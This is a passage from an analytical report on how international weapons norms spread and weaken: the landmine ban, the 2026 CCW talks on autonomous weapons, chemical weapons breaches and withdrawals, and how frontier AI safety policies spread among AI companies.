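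By the same reasoning, the United States, Russia and China were critical states too, because all three held large stocks of mines. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that a cascade needs some critical states but not all of them. This makes the idea hard to test, because it fits almost any treaty that succeeds. It is more useful to note that the willing states could prevent much of the harm themselves. Many of the victims lived in countries such as Cambodia, Angola and Mozambique, whose governments could stop laying mines and start clearing them without permission from the United States or Russia.

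The political scientist Margarita Petrova goes further and argues that opposition from the great powers helped. *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova, 2019) compares the landmine treaty with the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs over an area. In Petrova's view, resistance by the major military powers gave smaller states a chance to lead in both cases, and campaigners praised them for taking it. Finnemore and Sikkink expect states to join a cascade in order to conform. On Petrova's account, the first states to join wanted to stand out, and the cascade started earlier than the standard model allows, so the threshold passed in May 1997 may have had no special importance. But governments rarely record that they acted for praise, and campaigners usually praise leaders and criticise laggards at the same time, so it is hard to tell which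 worked.

### Effects on states that never joined

Landmine Monitor, the campaign's annual survey, first appeared in 1999. It has found that more than 50 states once produced anti-personnel mines, that only about a dozen had not given up production by the early 2020s, and that there is hardly any legal trade in the weapon. Stigma may explain some of this, but a simpler mechanism is that most governments joined the treaty, so exporters in countries that stayed out lost them as customers.

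American policy shows that a state can change a great deal without joining the treaty, and can easily change back. Congress halted exports of mines in October 1992, the month the campaign began, so the treaty cannot have caused that decision. In 2004 President Bush dropped Clinton's goal of joining the treaty. President Obama limited the use of mines to Korea in 2014, President Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022, then sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. Because of the norm, each president had to explain his policy on landmines, but none had to ask Congress or notify other governments before changing it, as a party to the treaty would have to before withdrawing.

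The ban constrained Russia even less, and Russian forces have laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022. The war has also weakened the ban among its members, and some European members have recently withdrawn, as ThePrint notes.

### Autonomous weapons in the same forum

Parties to the CCW began to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014, a year after the international campaign against them started. A review conference in December 2021 ended without an agreement after eight years of discussion, according to Klare's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. Amnesty International UK reported that Russia and the United States were the most notable opponents of an agreement. Because a powerful minority was blocking a majority, Amnesty compared the situation to the one that had led to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Campaigners began to think they needed a process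 separate from the CCW, and ministers from Austria and New Zealand called for new international law.

No government invited others to sign a treaty on autonomous weapons, as Canada had done for landmines. In 2023 the parties instead told a group of government experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years, according to a UN transcript. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries called the group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and more than 70 did a year later. The experts adopted their final report on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes it as "significantly watered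 down" but records that more states than ever wanted binding rules.

At the next review conference, seven governments that wanted a treaty (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

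### The review conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Reuters had already reported that the US and Russia looked set to oppose binding rules (Le Poidevin, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, 2026). Russia held up the first day with a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026), and the organisers had to cancel some of the formal meetings.

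The campaign's running count, published as *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, included states that were only open to negotiating one. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) also put support at around 100 countries and named the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. According to the legal news site Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, citing an earlier paper in which it had asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and defence needs. Most governments answered that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind.

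Scholars use the term "norm antipreneur" for an actor that works to block a new norm and defend existing practice. The consensus rule gives such an actor a great advantage, because the actor can block a proposal without persuading anyone. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) followed the wording of the mandate through the week.

| Time | Proposed task for the next two years |
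|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Work on "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
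| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By Thursday, in Løvold's account, the United States and Russia were both weakening the text, but Russia alone forced the last change. It reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and diplomats heard that its head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November.

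Under the mandate, the same group of experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or something weaker. The parties will then decide on its legal form, again by consensus. The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward in a statement reprinted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the parties had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026). A diplomat from a country that wanted a treaty told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

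The new mandate is a small advance on the 2023 one. The experts used to work on elements of an instrument, and now they will work on the instrument itself. But the new mandate makes no progress on whether the instrument will be binding, which is the question that divides the parties. Any single state can still prevent a treaty in 2028.

### Explaining the different outcomes

The CCW has produced a ban before. In 1995 its members outlawed lasers designed to blind people, after the United States had dropped its objections and before armies had brought the lasers into general use. States banned cluster munitions in the same way as landmines. After talks in the CCW stalled in 2006, Norway invited willing states to a separate process, and 94 countries signed a treaty in December 2008.

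| | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Landmines, 1997 | Cluster munitions, 2008 | Autonomous weapons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armies already used them widely | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Victims were easy to identify | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Definition | Clear | Clear | Clear after hard bargaining | Provisional |
| Major powers opposed a ban | Not by the end | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Willing states left the CCW | No | Yes | Yes | No |
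| Result | Binding ban | Binding ban | Binding ban | Two more years of drafting |

States can ban a weapon before it is widely used, as they did with blinding lasers, which had hardly reached the battlefield. Such a ban can even be easier, since no army depends on the weapon yet. That advantage may be running out for autonomous weapons, although the evidence about their use is contradictory. The International Committee of the Red Cross declared them "already a reality" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (August 2026). Yet Swissinfo reported in the months before the conference that neither the UN nor the Red Cross could confirm that anyone had used them. Both can be right if armies have such weapons but outsiders can't tell whether the machine or its operator chose the target.

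That uncertainty is also why the campaign has so few victims to present. Landmine survivors knew which weapon had injured them, and some travelled to conferences and met ministers. A person wounded by a drone usually cannot know whether a human selected them as a target. Opponents of autonomous weapons therefore have to argue mostly from principle and from reports of what the technology can do. The campaign against blinding lasers succeeded without victims, but the great powers had little reason to resist that ban.

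Rosert and Sauer (2021), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against blinding lasers and landmines, and doubted that it could succeed by copying them. A mine is an object that an inspector can pick up, whereas autonomy is a function that an army could add to many kinds of weapon, sometimes by changing only the software. Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to focus less on banning a category of weapon and more on a general duty to keep human control over the use of force.

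The record of the talks supports their point about definitions. The experts' working text, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, and the group accepted this only provisionally. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records a dispute over the word "lethal". China, India, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, among others, wanted to keep it. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and many others thought it unnecessary, partly because the laws of war do not distinguish weapons by whether they kill. The experts did take up the idea of human control, and their draft required "context appropriate human judgment and control". The talks failed anyway, and Russia's rejection of any negotiations suggests that a better definition would not have been enough. The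 proposed norm against superintelligence has the same weakness as a ban on autonomous weapons, because both concern what a system can do, not what it is made of.

Military value explains much more. In 1996 a study for the Red Cross by a retired British officer found that mines had rarely decided a battle. The same year, fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. Few officers would write such a letter about autonomous weapons. Armies want them because they keep working when an enemy jams the radio link to the operator, and because one soldier can supervise many of them. Campaigners against autonomous weapons therefore have to ask governments to give up an advantage that rivals may keep, whereas campaigners against landmines could say that mines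 were of little use.

Military value still cannot be the whole explanation, because the great powers refused to join the landmine ban too. The other states responded differently in the two cases. In Oslo in 1997 they kept their text and let the United States leave. In Geneva in 2026 they had enough votes to do the same, if all 98 states in the campaign's count were parties to the convention and would have voted for negotiations, since two-thirds of 128 is 86. They chose instead to keep Russia and the United States in the talks, and to do so they gave up the word "protocol" and then the word "negotiate".

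The 1997 landmine treaty had much of its effect in the states that signed it, because many of the mines lay in their own fields. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia and Israel would leave out some of the main countries that develop them. Governments that fear an attack by Russia may also hesitate to accept a limit that Russia has rejected. Any group of states that tried to ban a kind of frontier AI without the countries where the leading companies work would have to weigh the same concerns.

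Some observers and former military officials now say that states should be ready to start a process outside the CCW. Løvold thinks that states no longer have a choice if they are serious. A separate treaty could not stop Russian or American programmes, but it could deprive manufacturers of foreign customers, as the mine ban did, and it would give campaigners a written standard to hold non-members to. Its sponsors would need one government willing to set a date, as Axworthy did, and to accept that several of the most important states would not join.

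## Chemical weapons, broken prohibitions and treaty withdrawals

Once enough states have accepted a ban, the danger is that members will break it or leave it. Five European states have left the mine ban since December 2025, which tests whether a cascade can reverse. Armies have repeatedly broken the ban on chemical weapons since 1915, yet it is stricter than ever and nearly every state has accepted it.

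### A ban on a weapon that nobody had

At the 1899 Hague conference on the laws of war, most of the governments promised not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". No army had such a shell, and the American delegate, the naval officer Alfred Mahan, refused to sign partly because he thought the delegates would be voting without knowing what the weapon could do. Opponents of a ban on superintelligence can make the same objection.

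On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry chlorine into the Allied trenches. Germany denied that this broke the declaration, arguing that a cylinder is not a projectile. Britain released chlorine at Loos five months later. By 1918 all the main armies on the western front were using gas, which killed about 90,000 soldiers during the war.

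The Geneva Protocol of 1925 restored the ban in a broader form, outlawing the use in war of poisonous gases by any method, along with bacteriological weapons. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Richard Price finds that the American chemical industry accidentally helped to bring this about. It wanted tariffs against German competitors, so it joined the army's gas service in warning that gas would decide the next war and could wipe out whole cities. Many people concluded that governments should ban gas. The same lobby then helped to keep the Senate from approving the Protocol, which the United States ratified only in 1975. This precedent is relevant to the criticism that AI companies profit from warnings of extinction, because the chemical industry's exaggerations strengthened a ban that it opposed.

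The Protocol did not ban making or storing gas, and many governments reserved the right to use gas if attacked with it, so in practice it was a promise not to use gas first. Italy broke that promise in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, when its aircraft dropped mustard gas on soldiers and civilians. Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used gas in China. In the Second World War, the armies fighting in Europe did not use gas against one another, although they held large stocks and Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked. This restraint applied only to combat, and the Nazi regime murdered prisoners with gas in its death camps.

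### Why armies held back

Fear of retaliation is the simplest explanation. Britain and Germany could each have dropped gas on the other's cities, while Ethiopia and China had no gas to retaliate with. But Britain and Germany could also retaliate against ordinary bombing, and they still destroyed each other's cities with explosives and fire. The Pacific war is hard to explain this way too. By 1945 Japan had little means of retaliating against the United States, and American planners considered using gas to kill soldiers dug into caves and tunnels, but the United States did not use it.

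Gas may also have been a poor weapon. It drifts with the wind, a soldier with a good mask can survive it, and an attacker has to advance over the ground it has contaminated. These are good reasons not to use gas against a well-equipped army, but they explain less about the caves. They also don't hold for enemies without protection, against whom Italy found gas useful in the 1930s and Iraq did in the 1980s.

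*Which Norms Matter?* (Legro, 1997) compares restrictions from between the world wars on gas, submarine attacks against merchant ships, and bombing civilians. Only the restriction on gas held. The submarine rules were at least as clear and well established, so the strength of the rules can't explain the difference. Legro attributes it to military culture, meaning the ideas about how to fight that an organisation teaches its officers. The German navy believed in submarine raids on trade and the British air force had built its identity around bombing, but no major army saw gas as its own way of winning a war.

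Price explains the restraint by the history of the ban. Europeans had long despised poison as a weapon of treachery, and the Hague conference of 1899 outlawed it in a separate rule. Campaigners and diplomats built the ban on gas on the older ban on poison. From then on, gas was a category of its own, and a government that wanted to use it had to justify itself in a way it never had to for a new explosive. Price's explanation is closer to Legro's than it looks, since officers may have disliked gas partly because of the taboo.

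Deterrence and protective equipment predict fairly well who suffered gas attacks, because the victims were nearly always people who could neither protect themselves nor retaliate. They don't explain why almost every government has now given up the right to have chemical weapons. A government that relied on deterrence alone would have kept them.

### What the inspectors do

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran from 1983, and in March 1988 it killed several thousand Kurds with gas in Halabja. The United Nations condemned the use of gas but imposed no sanctions for it. Governments did speed up negotiations that had dragged on for years, and in 1993 they opened the Chemical Weapons Convention for signature. It took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members. Israel has signed without ratifying, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed.

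The convention bans making, storing and transferring chemical weapons as well as using them. It also created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2013. The OPCW is a carrier institution, an organisation that monitors and enforces a norm after campaigners have launched it. Each member state must declare its weapons and the factories that made them. Inspectors check the declaration, seal the stock, and watch while the owner destroys it. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes, most of it Russian or American. The United States destroyed the last declared weapon in July 2023, eleven years after the latest deadline the convention allowed.

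Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, because companies that make pesticides, dyes or plastics handle ingredients that could go into weapons. The convention lists these chemicals and sets quantities above which a plant must report and admit inspectors. American chemical manufacturers supported this system and hosted trial inspections. Applied to frontier AI, it would resemble the candidate norm of outside testing more than a prohibition. The convention's checks on destruction would be hard to reproduce for AI, because inspectors can weigh nerve agent before it is burned, whereas a company that deletes a dangerous model could keep a copy.

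The inspectors can verify only what they know about. A member that suspects another of hiding weapons may request a "challenge inspection" at short notice, but no member has ever requested one.

### Syria and Ukraine

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The United States threatened to attack Syria. Under a deal Russia helped arrange, Syria joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its forces then went on using chlorine, which has so many civilian uses that no state has to give it up, and in April 2017 they used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun.

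Russia protected its ally Syria in November 2017 by vetoing the renewal of a joint inquiry by the UN and the OPCW that had blamed the Syrian government for chemical attacks. The OPCW's members then bypassed the Security Council, voting in 2018 to let the organisation's own staff name those responsible for attacks in Syria. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights in the organisation. The United States had already fired missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017, and France and Britain joined it in a second attack in 2018. The Syrian government denied responsibility for the attacks until it fell in December 2024.

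Russia's conduct in Ukraine is now the main test of the norm. In 2024 the OPCW confirmed that CS, a tear gas, was present on the battlefield there. Police may use tear gas, but the convention forbids it as a method of warfare. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) says that a Ukrainian investigation, assisted by the OPCW, concluded in November 2026 that Russian forces had used tear gas. The investigators linked a grenade dropped from a drone to Russian forces, and prosecutors have named a Russian commander as a suspect in a related series of attacks, as Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026) reports.

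Russia's envoy replied that the 79-page report rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, while 35 countries and the European Union welcomed the report (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). Russia also told the OPCW's executive council that Ukrainian troops had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, on 6 January and 17 April 2026. Russian state television reported the claim (Aleshin, 2026, *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия*). The Russian daily Izvestia reported that Moscow hopes the OPCW's experts will visit in 2027 (Fenin, 2026, *Следствие везли*).

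Russia's denial contrasts with the American position during the Vietnam War. In the 1960s American forces used tear gas in combat on a large scale, and their government openly acknowledged it, arguing that the Geneva Protocol did not cover tear gas. The UN General Assembly voted in 1969 that it did, with the United States, Australia and Portugal against. Russia hasn't made the American argument and accepts that using tear gas in combat is a serious charge, which suggests that the norm covers more than it did sixty years ago. But this has done little for soldiers in the trenches, since the attacks continued after the OPCW's first findings.

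### Signs that a norm is weakening

Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish a norm's strength from the behaviour it is supposed to change, so a breach alone doesn't show that a norm is weak. Scholars look at how others respond to the breach and how the accused government explains itself. A government that denies the act concedes that it would be wrong, while one that defends the act in public is asking others to change the standard. Third parties that condemn the act show that they still hold the standard, but if they imitate it, they have probably stopped believing that anyone will enforce the standard.

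| Breach | What the accused said | What others did | Who else used gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1915 | The declaration covers only projectiles | Protested, then retaliated | Britain, within five months |
| Italy, 1935–36 | Denied it, then called it a reprisal | Protested; weak sanctions over the invasion | Japan in China, but no army in Europe |
| Iraq, 1983–88 | Denied it, then said Iran had used gas first | UN condemnation without sanctions | Unproven claims against Iran |
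| Syria, 2013–18 | Denied it and blamed rebels | Missile strikes, sanctions, loss of vote | The armed group Islamic State |
| Russia, since 2022 | Denied it and blamed Ukraine | Condemnation and sanctions | Unproven claims against Ukraine |

Only the first breach, Germany's in 1915, led to general imitation. Germany was also the only government in the table that began by offering a legal excuse for something it admitted doing. But five cases are too few to separate the effect of the excuse from that of the situation. The victims in 1915 also had chemical factories, an urgent military reason to retaliate and no institution to appeal to.

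Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argue in *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012) that norms can disappear through a cascade in reverse, in which one actor breaks the norm, nobody punishes it, and others follow until the norm no longer guides anyone. Submarine warfare is a good example. In 1936 the naval powers confirmed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before the ship's crew was safe. Germany, Britain and the United States all ignored the rule in the Second World War. At Nuremberg the judges declined to increase the German admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence for these breaches, partly because the American admiral Chester Nimitz had testified that his own submarines did the same.

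Sarah Percy and Wayne Sandholtz argue in *Why Norms Rarely Die* (2022) that scholars have mistaken other changes for the death of norms. States may have replaced or altered a norm, or the practice it governed may have faded. They add that a particular rule rests on deeper norms, such as the protection of civilians, which can produce a new rule after the old one fails. Sandholtz's earlier work on wartime plunder gives an example. The Nazis looted Europe on a vast scale, and the victors of 1945 responded by entrenching the rule against plunder.

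The two sides partly mean different things by the death of a norm. Panke and Petersohn look at whether states follow it, while Percy and Sandholtz look at whether anyone still holds it. The ban on gas died in the first sense in 1915 but survived in the second, since governments wrote it again in 1925. That is some comfort for most norms, but much less for a norm against building superintelligence before its makers have shown it to be safe. If the campaigners are right about the danger, the first serious breach might leave nobody able to rebuild the norm.

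Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann argue that disputes about how to apply a norm tend to strengthen it, because the parties clarify what it requires, whereas disputes about whether the norm is right tend to weaken it. Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, finds this too simple, because a new norm needs precedents and opponents can prevent any from accumulating by disputing each application. A single precedent loses its force after one contrary case. The ban on gas has more than a century of precedents, so it can survive a breach that would badly damage a new norm about testing AI models.

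### The advantages of defending existing practice

Norm antipreneurs, such as Russia in the talks on autonomous weapons, have two chances to stop a new norm. They can first deny that there is a problem, usually by calling the campaigners alarmist. Bloomfield draws here on later work by Legro, who found that people rarely abandon an established idea unless it fails catastrophically. If campaigners prove there is a problem, antipreneurs can attack the proposed solution, which is untried and will disrupt arrangements that people have already invested in. Legro also found that even a failed idea usually survives unless a credible alternative already has supporters.

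International institutions give them other advantages besides the consensus rule. Many require a large majority for any change, and a state can refuse to accept a court's jurisdiction, which keeps the court from setting a precedent. Opponents can also delay. In 2007 the UN Secretary-General asked for a small increase in staff to promote the "responsibility to protect", the idea that states must protect people from mass atrocities. Opponents in the budget committee held up the money until 2010.

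These advantages go to whichever side defends the established practice, and whaling shows how that side can change. The International Whaling Commission needed a three-quarters majority to change its quotas, which at first protected the whaling countries. Their opponents recruited new members, raising the total from 17 in 1979 to 39 in 1982, and won a ban on commercial whaling. The same rule then protected the ban. With 89 members split about evenly, Japan needed about 90 more supporters to reverse it, not the 45 or so that Bloomfield estimated, because each recruit also raises the total of which Japan needs three-quarters. Japan gave up in 2019, left the commission and resumed commercial whaling.

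These advantages belonged to opponents of a chemical weapons ban in 1925 and now belong to the ban's defenders. No binding norm yet exists against building more capable AI, so the companies and governments that want to keep building it have the advantages. By Legro's argument, they would lose most of them only after a catastrophic failure, and only if campaigners had a workable alternative ready.

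### Five countries leave the mine ban

Japan left because it could not change a rule, and five members of the mine ban treaty have also left. A state may withdraw six months after notifying the UN and explaining its reasons. Human Rights Watch (2025) lists the dates when the five gave notice. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), a brief for an Estonian defence institute, lists the dates when they joined.

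| State | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five governments cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and they have said they will still obey the other laws of war. Estonia wrote of "exceptional circumstances", although the treaty's members promise never to use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania plan a fortified belt up to 50 kilometres deep along their borders with Russia and Belarus, and would lay the mines there only if fighting began.

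The war had also weakened the argument that mines rarely decided battles, which had helped campaigners win the ban in the 1990s. In 2023 Russian forces behind fortified lines more than 800 kilometres long stopped a Ukrainian offensive. Delval and Rogers credit dense minefields with a significant part in that, though the mines included anti-vehicle ones, which the treaty permits. Governments accept a norm more readily when they think they will lose little by complying, but evidence that they would lose a lot can then weaken their support. Campaigners who tell governments they would lose nothing by slowing AI run the same risk.

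The other members responded mildly. At their meeting in December 2025 they expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, objected that this was too weak (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Canada regretted the decisions but blamed Russia. Members were firmer with Ukraine, which had announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. They declared that the treaty doesn't allow suspension. Ukraine argued that nobody could have foreseen a full-scale invasion when it joined. Delval and Rogers find this argument hard to sustain, since the treaty's purpose is to restrain armies at war.

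By early December 2026, when Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reviewed the treaty, no state had followed the first five in leaving. Two states had joined while those five were preparing to leave: the Marshall Islands in March 2025 and Tonga in June, two days before the Baltic states gave notice (Landmine Monitor, 2025). Members have also kept carrying out the treaty. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that clearance teams destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, and Croatia announced in March 2026 that it had cleared its last minefield.

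The practical effects of the withdrawals are still to come. Finland plans to buy a million mines for €100 million and start production in 2028 (Zaghloul, 2026, *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*), and Poland also intends to make them. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, but the withdrawals did not cause this. Half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which belonged to the treaty (Associated Press, 2026, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*).

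Granovetter's model can be used to estimate how far the treaty is from collapse. Suppose that a government stays in as long as the share of states that are members is at least as high as its own threshold. About 160 of the world's 197 states remain, or 82 percent. If thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, membership unravels from there only if the average threshold is above about 73 percent. States that gave up their mines because the weapons kill their own farmers have no reason to set a threshold that high.

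The withdrawals look different if governments pay attention mainly to their neighbours. Six NATO members have a land border with Russia, and all six belonged to the treaty at the start of 2025. Just over a year later, only Norway still did. This looks like a cascade in reverse, but the five that left may have reacted separately to the same threat. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states announced their intention together in March 2025, and Finland followed in April, although its officials had begun to study the question before that. Acting together probably made leaving easier, since no single country had to take all the blame.

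Norway stayed in the treaty, which suggests that the threat alone did not determine which states left. It hosted the 1997 negotiations and was among the first to ratify, whereas the five that left all joined at least four years after the treaty took effect. Finnemore and Sikkink expect late adopters to conform for the sake of their standing, and such states may be less attached to the norm when their security is at stake. Norway may also have less use for mines, because its border with Russia is short and far to the north.

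The treaty's rules affected the timing. A member at war when its six-month notice period ends stays bound until the war is over, which is why Ukraine could not leave. Delval and Rogers think the five withdrew in 2025 because they still lawfully could. The clause was meant to hold states to the ban when they would most want to escape it, but it also gave those that feared a war a reason to leave in peacetime. An agreement to limit frontier AI would face the same problem if it barred withdrawal during a crisis, because a government that expected a rival to cheat would have to leave before it had proof.

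## How safety commitments spread from one AI developer to others

Twelve AI companies published safety policies in the eighteen months from September 2023, though no law required them to, and most of the policies have a similar structure. A company can rewrite its policy whenever its leaders agree, whereas the states that left the mine ban had to give six months' notice. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises only to publish each new version by the day it takes effect.

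### Why organisations in one field grow alike

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave the standard explanation for this kind of resemblance in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983). They looked at whole fields, including producers, suppliers, customers and regulators. Organisations in a young field differ a great deal, but they grow more alike as the field matures, whether or not this makes them more efficient. DiMaggio and Powell attributed this to pressure, imitation and professional training.

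Organisations face pressure from those they depend on, as when a factory installs pollution controls because a regulator can close it. Governments are the most important source of pressure on AI developers. In May 2026 OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company already had its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, and kept it as the basis for its decisions about the most serious risks.

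Imitation is common when nobody is sure what works. DiMaggio and Powell give the example of Japan in the late nineteenth century, whose government sent officials to study the French army and courts and the British navy and postal system. AI developers are at least as uncertain, because nobody has a settled way to measure how close a model is to helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) has said it wanted its policy to be an example that could inspire other companies. Similar terms in other companies' policies suggest that some did draw on it. Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels", Amazon has "Critical Capability Thresholds", and OpenAI and Microsoft both use "high" and "critical" as their top grades of risk.

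Professional training makes organisations alike because people who learned the same things and know one another take the same ideas to different employers. Anthropic's founders, for example, had worked at OpenAI. The nearest thing to a professional body for dangerous-capability testing is METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it gives technical help to the European AI Office. METR's *Published company policies* shows that it also offers companies draft frameworks and advice on writing their own. The companies have given METR access to their models, so METR depends partly on the goodwill of the companies that adopt the standard it spreads.

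In practice, it is hard to tell why a developer adopted a safety policy. Amazon may have written its policy because governments asked for one, because Anthropic had one, or because its staff had talked to METR. The dates of adoption help a little in distinguishing these explanations.

### From one policy to twelve

In 2023 METR, then part of another research organisation, proposed that a developer decide in advance which capabilities would be dangerous, test its models for them, and name the safeguards it must have ready before a model reached each level. If the safeguards weren't ready, the developer would stop. Anthropic adopted the first such policy on 19 September 2023. It called its levels "AI Safety Levels", after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs, a clear case of grafting. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing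 development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level.

OpenAI followed with a safety framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with one in May 2024, a few days before the AI summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to publish a safety framework before the February 2025 summit in France, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Only three of the sixteen already had a detailed policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies signed later.

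| Date | Companies with a policy | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1 | Anthropic |
| December 2023 | 2 | OpenAI |
| May 2024 | 3 | Google DeepMind |
| March 2025 | 12 | Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia |
| December 2025 | 12 | None |

The last figure comes from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The rise from three to twelve fits pressure better than a cascade, in which each adopter makes the next more likely. Most of the newcomers published their policies shortly before the February 2025 deadline, and nobody else did for the rest of the year. Axworthy's deadline similarly hurried governments into signing the landmine treaty. Some of the eight signatories without a policy may also have concluded that the promise didn't concern them, because they no longer trained models near the frontier.

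None of the twelve companies is Chinese, although three Chinese developers, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not, but they were among seventeen Chinese companies that signed domestic commitments in December 2024. Those commitments cover safety testing and transparency but set no capability thresholds at which a company must stop. In the United States, the main developments of 2026 concerned companies that already had policies. Anthropic rewrote its policy, and OpenAI added a second document and began to revise its first. Any new count would also be harder to interpret because California now requires large developers to publish a framework, and a company that obeys the law has not necessarily accepted the norm.

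METR's December 2025 survey also compared what the policies contain.

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for changing the policy | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
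| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The least burdensome elements are nearly universal, and those that could delay a product are rarer. Three of the twelve policies (those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia) don't contain capability thresholds, the feature that distinguished METR's idea from an ordinary statement of good intentions. The dangers covered also vary. Most policies include biological weapons and cyberattacks, and half include the automation of AI research, but Cohere's concentrates on harms such as malware and illegal discrimination. Both strong and weak documents could satisfy the Seoul commitment to publish a framework, so the number of policies overstates how far the norm had spread. Eight companies had adopted the stopping norm on paper, and it is the most demanding of the four candidate norms apart from the prohibition on superintelligence.

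### Clauses that depend on rivals

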